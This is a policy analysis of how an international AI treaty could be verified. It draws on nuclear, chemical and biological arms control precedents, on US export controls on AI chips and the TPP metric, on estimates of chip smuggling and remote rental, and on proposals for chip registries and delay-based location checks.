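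The purpose rule keeps the ban up to date, and the list gives inspectors something to check. An AI treaty could do the same by listing objects for routine inspection and banning a purpose more broadly, but a breach could go unnoticed if it involved nothing on the list.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has only the purpose rule. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it lists no agents and has no declared sites for inspectors to visit. Quantity means less for a living organism than for a chemical, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a vast weapons programme for years. Later talks on a verification protocol failed, partly, according to Daley, because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

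### Who inspects, and how

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns across treaties using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database records 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Who inspects under treaties between two states? | The two states inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. |
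| Who inspects under treaties among many states? | An international institution does so in 47.4 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent under two-state treaties. |
| Which treaties protect satellites and other national means? | All 10 clauses against interfering with them, and all 7 bans on concealment, are in two-state treaties. |
| Who uses remote monitoring? | Institutions use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. |

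These institutions vary widely in scale. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has roughly 100 inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty among many states would need its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main check and site visits as a backup. They also propose that anomalies in computing data automatically trigger some inspections. In their reading of the record, states tend not to demand a special inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator.

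The data show what states have agreed to, but not which arrangements caught violations. The clauses protecting satellites come mostly from a short series of treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they reflect one relationship more than a general rule. An AI agreement between the United States and China might follow that model and have no international inspectorate.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three limits to the analogy with AI. One is dual use: sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The contrast is weaker for uranium and many of the listed chemicals, which also have civilian uses. Inspectors check their quantities and the sites that hold them, and could make similar checks under a limit on the size of training runs.

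Staffing may be a harder problem. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspectorate also loses experienced staff because it limits employment to seven years.

The remaining limit is how quickly the rules can be revised. The chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules for AI would need constant revision. A treaty that needed every member to ratify each revision, as the IAEA's protocol did, could not keep up.

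### What followed a violation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties. The IAEA can withdraw its technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied and suspend a member's privileges. In serious cases it reports to the UN Security Council, where governments decide how to respond.

North Korea shows that detection alone may not stop a country from building a bomb. In 1992 the IAEA's first inspections under a comprehensive agreement found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After years of negotiations, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states had 14 years' warning but found no way to stop it that they were willing to use.

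Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. The IAEA concluded several years later that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, but by then Syria was sliding into civil war, and no major diplomatic effort followed.

Inspectors have also lost access in Iran because of military force. They have been unable to enter its key nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock that month, at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month. In November 2026, seventeen months after the attacks, it reported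 that it still could not rule out a diversion.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces threats of further attack. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

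The INF Treaty ended over a single violation. Twenty-six years after it took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. The treaty's own inspections had ended about 13 years earlier, so the evidence came from American intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that this monitoring was adequate. The United States later withdrew, which removed the limit for both sides instead of bringing Russia back into compliance.

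New START ended without a dispute over hidden missiles. The Republic reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, saying it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but it promised to respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

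President Trump wants a new treaty that also includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it insists that both countries make deep cuts before it accepts limits. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the three leaders promised talks on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but announced no arms control agreement.

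### Plutonium and chips

Whether states could verify a limit depended mostly on whether they could detect and count what it covered. They could do both for silos, large explosions and declared plutonium, and the counts were accurate. They could not do either reliably for biological agents, which were also hard to distinguish from permitted materials. But an accurate count did not guarantee that a treaty achieved its goal. SALT I did not limit warheads, and the danger grew as their number increased. Iraq built its nuclear programme outside the declared inventory that inspectors checked. States needed leverage most after a violation, but they often lacked it.

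The record is too small to rank the tests more precisely. States also tend to agree only to limits they expect they can check, and some may have complied because they did not want to cheat.

Plutonium is the usual comparison for AI chips, and it fits some tests better than others.

| Test | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. | Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. |
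| Distinguishability | Reactors and weapons draw on the same material. | Civilian and military models run on the same chips. |
| Countability | Much of it is powder or liquid, which inspectors can measure only approximately. | Chips are separate items that can carry serial numbers. |
| Detectability | It emits radiation and leaves particles behind. | A chip leaves no such trace, though a large site needs visible power and cooling. |
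| Tolerable intrusion | A visit reveals little about other industries. | The chips process valuable models and private data. |
| Durability | The significant quantity was the same in 2001 and 2022. | Better training methods get the same result from fewer chips. |
| Leverage | Suppliers can withhold fuel and equipment. | Few factories can make the most advanced chips. |

Baker is cautiously optimistic about the comparison with nuclear arms control. States have already accepted inspections about as costly and intrusive as a chip treaty might need, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. The strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections of medium-range missiles, for example, prepared the way for inspections of long-range ones. But the argument covers only large-scale training on specialised chips, and it depends on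 engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check those chips without exposing their users' secrets. Baker also expects governments to accept less cost to verify an AI treaty than a nuclear one, at least while they give AI security a lower priority.

Chips differ from plutonium in how a state can cheat. To make a bomb from declared plutonium, a state has to take it out of storage, and an inspector can find it missing. Chips can carry out a forbidden training run without leaving their racks, so the inventory stays correct throughout the violation.

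In this respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, which can make reactor fuel one month and bomb material the next without being moved. Besides counting machines at enrichment plants, the IAEA checks the layout, samples the uranium and sometimes arrives at short notice. A data centre has no uranium to sample, so inspectors would need a trustworthy record of what the chips had computed. Baker suggests that the chips could keep this record in a log that reveals any attempt to alter it.

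## What export controls chose to count

Governments have been counting AI chips since 2022 without any treaty obligation to do so. The United States requires a licence to send the fastest ones to China. To enforce this, US officials have had to define "fastest" numerically, track shipments through third countries and revise the definition when companies or smugglers got around it.

An arms control treaty binds the states that have agreed to it and usually gives each of them some means of checking the others. Export controls instead apply to companies that sell the supplier country's goods. The target country has made no commitments, makes no declarations and decides whether to let foreign officials see what it bought. Export controls therefore take less diplomacy than a treaty, but they work only while the target cannot get the goods elsewhere.

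### Lists, buyers and purposes

Suppliers usually coordinate, because one country's refusal achieves little if another sells the same goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members keep a "trigger list" of items such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment. Exporting any of these triggers a requirement that the buyer accept IAEA safeguards. Since 1992, buyers outside the five recognised nuclear powers have generally had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

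The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers. Its 42 members agree on a common list, but each decides which licences to grant. Changes to the list need consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block them. China is not a member.

A list entry describes an item by properties that an exporter can look up, such as a chip's speed, so nobody has to judge what the buyer wants it for. End-user rules also take account of who the buyer is. Exporters need permission to supply blacklisted firms and may have to collect written promises from others. Catch-all rules also take account of the buyer's purpose. They require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer intends a forbidden use. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to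 selling computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory when it had reason to know how the laboratory would use them.

Suppliers can also ask to inspect goods after delivery, but the host government must allow the visit. When the United States issued its first AI chip rules in October 2022, it warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented such checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

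### The limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for the chip rules is a set of American export limits on high-performance computers, which can simulate nuclear explosions and break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design. In the early 1990s, a machine rated at 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer.

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, where civilian buyers needed a licence above these limits:

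| Year | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| Mid-2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the export rules for supercomputers. A fixed limit would soon have stopped American firms from exporting office computers. Buyers could also connect many permitted machines into one powerful system, so Congress's audit agency concluded in 2000 that limits on single computers were ineffective.

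In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). The formula is

APP = sum over all processors of (W × R)

where R is a processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers and W is 0.9 for vector processors, a type common in older supercomputers, or 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75, which ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations a second. By 2018 it was 29, or about 97 trillion.

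Exporters could calculate both measures easily, but neither was durable. As computers improved, they exceeded the limits without anyone cheating. The newer formula also left out most of what makes an AI chip fast, because it was based on calculations with 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations often need these, while AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### Redesigning chips to fit the rules

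The October 2022 rules used a score suited to AI, now called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

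The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by making chips that missed one. It sold China the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Permitted | Restricted |
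| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Permitted | Restricted |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Permitted | Permitted until April 2025 |

Slower links make it harder to train one model on many chips, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, closed this gap from November 2023. The new definition dropped link speed and restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A lower band of restrictions began at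 a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below both limits. It also had faster memory than the H100, which helps with inference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. Those imports had the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which implies about 1.5 million H20s at the chips' rated speeds. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports.

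In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule in January. Officials used to presume they would refuse applications, but now consider them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 limit.

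The new policy has conditions that resemble treaty provisions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

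IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the rule by arguing that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that supervised sales would strengthen American industry. The 1990s limits changed mostly in response to the market, but this one changed because a president reversed a policy. It may change again, since Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

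### Smuggling

Other buyers smuggled restricted chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After discounting doubtful allegations and allowing for undetected smuggling, it reached about 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells, gave about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate from the two methods would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

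| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are less independent than they seem, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators notice, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each able to perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

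According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons.

Prosecutors have brought several large cases, most of them still undecided. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports an allegation that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically traces only $510 million of servers to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second case that month, concerning 750 servers worth about $170 million and false statements that they were not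 going to China.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers through third countries with false paperwork, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The US government counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

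The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows that counting chips can raise suspicion without resolving it. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or elsewhere. American and Singaporean officials visited the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation, but the government's announcement included no charges. By December 2026 prosecutors had also subpoenaed Nvidia, which they regard as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

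Epoch AI points out that selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly. Under an export control, the country best placed to find smuggled goods has no duty to look for them.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing any. American rules barred exports to China but let data-centre operators in permitted countries buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, as TechSpot explains. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

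The law made this gap awkward to close. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered some model weights and would have restricted overseas rental, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

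The rule of November 2026 replaces it and regulates rental by controlling the hardware. Under the main test described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another listed country.

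Press accounts convert this limit into different numbers of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H100s or H200s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both can be right, because newer chips have a higher TPP, about 36,000 for a B200. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit on training runs in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website.

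Several provisions anticipate evasion:

- Sites that pool their computing power count as one data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings.
- Chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
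- If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use.

Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

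The rule took effect too recently to show whether it works, and parts of it will be hard to check. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, if someone files an online report. The same chips can train other models, so a false report would be hard to detect from outside. A customer could also rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and apparently stay below the limit, but would struggle to use them all for a single training run.

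### A coalition of suppliers

The day before the United States announced the rule, it published the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), the ten countries promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

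Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, have great leverage over chip production, but the Atlantic Council lists both as partners that have not signed the Pax Silica declaration. Membership does not guarantee easy access to American chips. Singapore signed the declaration and was on the new licence list a day later, and the rule set a licence requirement for the Emirates too.

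### China's objection

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, interfering in trade between China and other countries, and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

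Much of this is fair. The rule applies to a transaction between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, and it depends on where the customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer computes. It can therefore cover a Chinese firm training a medical model but not an American firm training a more dangerous one. The stated aim of the January rule on the H200 is to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding America's. China therefore has reason to see the controls as a way to preserve an American lead, even if they also serve security.

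The United States has also traded away export controls. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended their measures, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes. Because the United States was willing to exchange its rule for minerals, the rule looks more like a bargaining chip than a safety limit.

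The objection is weaker against the principle of refusing sales. States may decide what their companies export, and China applied its own rare-earth controls worldwide. Washington can also point to evidence of large-scale smuggling. But if a treaty simply adopted the American rules, China would have to endorse a system designed to keep it behind, so the same limits would have to apply to American companies.

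### What a treaty could borrow

The most useful thing a treaty could take from export controls is a tested measure, total processing performance (TPP). Officials can use TPP to add up different chips on one scale, and exporters already classify their products by it. But a treaty's main text should not specify a number, because the United States has changed its chip rules substantially four times in about four years. A technical committee could revise the definitions, provided that neither side could do so alone.

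Customs methods would also help. Licence records show who bought chips, laboratory tests confirm what the chips are, and comparing one country's exports with another's imports can expose missing shipments. A treaty that made both governments share these records would improve on a system in which one of them has no reason to help. The treaty would also have to let China declare smuggled chips without punishment, or China's first inventory would probably be false.

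Suppliers can also put pressure on countries outside a treaty. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This leverage weakens as other suppliers appear, and Huawei is already trying to catch up with Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

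Export controls cannot provide mutual assurance. China cannot use them to observe American training runs, and Washington learns little from them about chips made in China or what any chip there is computing. The nuclear system addresses this problem by requiring countries to accept safeguards, including inspections, if they want items on the trigger list. Chip suppliers could likewise sell only to states that let inspectors check how the chips are used. This would reassure Beijing only if the United States accepted the same inspections at home, even though it can obtain most of its chips without anyone's permission.

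## AI chips as the object

A treaty that governs chips could use the performance score from American export rules, but it would have to apply the score to far more hardware. A treaty between rivals has to cover chips that never cross a border, including millions already running in data centres, as well as the exported chips that those rules cover.

### Which processors count

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, have drafted definitions for this purpose. Their draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website uses three terms:

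- An AI chip is a chip designed primarily for AI computations. Hardware designed for something else can also count if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex.
- An H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, which the draft sets at a TPP of 15,840.
- A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips that together exceed 16 H100-equivalents, which is a TPP of 253,440. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network.

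*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the same limit and would prohibit larger concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft bans a training run. A hundred such clusters working together would need less than three weeks, so the limit has to cover chips that work together even when they are in different places.

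The table applies the limit to several products, using the manufacturers' rated speeds.

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed the limit | An AI chip under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 17 | Yes |
| B200, a newer Nvidia chip | about 36,000 | 8 | Yes |
| A100, from 2020 | 4,992 | 51 | Yes |
| H20, designed to fit the American rules | about 2,370 | about 107 | Yes |
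| RTX 4090, a gaming card | about 5,300 | about 48 | Depends on the annex |
| Laptop with an AI unit rated at 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 320 | 793 | Depends on the annex |

Two servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit and so would not be covered, while one server with eight B200s would exceed it. The H20 was too slow to fall under the 2023 American controls, but it counts toward this limit because the draft sets no minimum speed for a single chip. Chips count even when switched off, so if the annex included gaming cards, a shop with 48 of them in stock would hold a covered cluster.

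Most proposals leave out consumer hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research judges that most general processors, and most graphics chips outside data centres, are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will have to adjust that threshold as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the possibility that people could pool gaming cards for training, as some already do to mine cryptocurrency. They expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice a large pool, but monitoring the cards themselves could mean monitoring people's own computers.

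### The argument for counting chips

The case for chips as the object has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building dangerous AI takes many specialised chips.
2. Few firms can make those chips.
3. Inspectors can count the chips and find out where they are.
4. Whoever tracks the chips therefore tracks the capacity to break the treaty.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but the number needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024 and would take 16 by about 2028. A state with more chips can still train a better model, so counting chips works better for a rule about the most capable models than for a rule about a fixed danger level. It works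 least well for a rule about running finished models, because a small one can run on a laptop.

### Who can make them

An advanced AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and a packaging process that joins them. The processor's smallest features require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon and come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that no rival has a comparable scale in the packaging process, called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three firms that make the fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory.

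Epoch AI has estimated how much of each component went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers, in 2025.

| Component | Suppliers | Share that went to the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC makes almost all | about 12 per cent |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms | over 90 per cent, by value |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC dominates | over 90 per cent, by value |

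Treaty inspectors at a processor plant would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger flow of chips for phones and computers, while nearly everything on a packaging line would be an AI chip. Inspectors could therefore start their count at the packaging line and check it against the processor and memory plants' records.

China's own production is the main exception to this concentration, and it is poorly documented. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes tighter export controls, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column gives no source for these figures and omits the chips' speed, which readers would need to convert the total into H100-equivalents.

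Chinese chip factories weaken an embargo more than they weaken a treaty. If China joined a treaty and let inspectors in, they could count chips at Huawei's suppliers as they would at TSMC. The MIRI draft lists a Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, among its examples of covered clusters. A secret factory would be a more serious problem, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible at present because making frontier chips takes such a large and complex plant. They expect this to remain true for some years, then become less so as fewer and lower-quality chips are enough for a violation.

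### A registry from factory to scrap

Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which owners and data-centre operators record which chips they have and where. Inspectors would visit to check a random sample, and cameras could watch for removals between visits. A registry that followed each chip through its life might work like this:

1. **Manufacture.** Inspectors count the silicon wafers that leave the processor plant, and the plant reports how many chips on each wafer pass their tests. It has to account for the failures too, or it could write off good chips as faulty.
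2. **Packaging.** The finished chip gets a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, which lets it prove its identity electronically. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key.
3. **Shipping.** Seller and buyer each report every transfer. If a distributor reports sending 1,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 900, the registry shows the gap.
4. **Installation.** The operator records the building and the server that hold each chip.
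5. **Resale.** The owner registers the new owner and location before the chip moves.
6. **Scrapping.** Inspectors watch the chip's destruction. Otherwise a state could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so the early steps of the supply chain involve few places. The middle steps are harder to track. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to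 abuse.

Inspectors can check a site's chip registry by testing a fairly small sample, using the same formula as nuclear inspectors. If a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and removed 500, inspectors who test 46 at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has removed only 17, enough for a covered cluster of H100s, they must test nearly 1,300 for the same chance. A low limit on cluster size therefore makes inspections much more laborious, even at declared sites.

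### The chips already in use

A registry started now would miss every chip already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of those chips an outsider can trace.

| Owner | Chips (millions) |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI can name | 15.7 |
| Chinese buyers, as a group | 1.12 |
| Other known and unknown owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times the limit on training runs in the MIRI draft.

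The numbers are less exact than they look because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* derives them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and does not identify individual chips. Suppliers may also record a sale when a chip reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone installs it. The "other" group includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own machines.

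In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated this group by about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 5 per cent of the world total. The error was about as large as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten would leave unaccounted for. These numbers imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Koopmanschap and Barten's figures may be in that unit rather than in individual chips.

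A treaty would even have to define the unit for measuring chips' computing power. Epoch AI rates chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses speed on 16-bit numbers or total processing performance (TPP). The two methods give the same rating for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but different ratings for other chips.

Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and its ownership data do not specify countries. Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and search buildings. A treaty could require each state to declare its stock on joining. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with manufacturers' records to estimate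 how many chips were missing, but they still would not know where to look for them.

### Checking location from a distance

A chip can help to prove where it is. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

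distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore and someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply takes at least 25 milliseconds. In practice it takes longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light and networks add delays.

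A server can check a chip's location by timing the chip's reply to a signal. A fast reply can prove that the chip is near the server, because a cheater can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A late reply may mean only that the network was busy. Relaying the signal through a computer in Singapore doesn't help a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, because the signal still has to travel to Shanghai and back. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the method is much harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise, and recommends combining it with a central chip registry.

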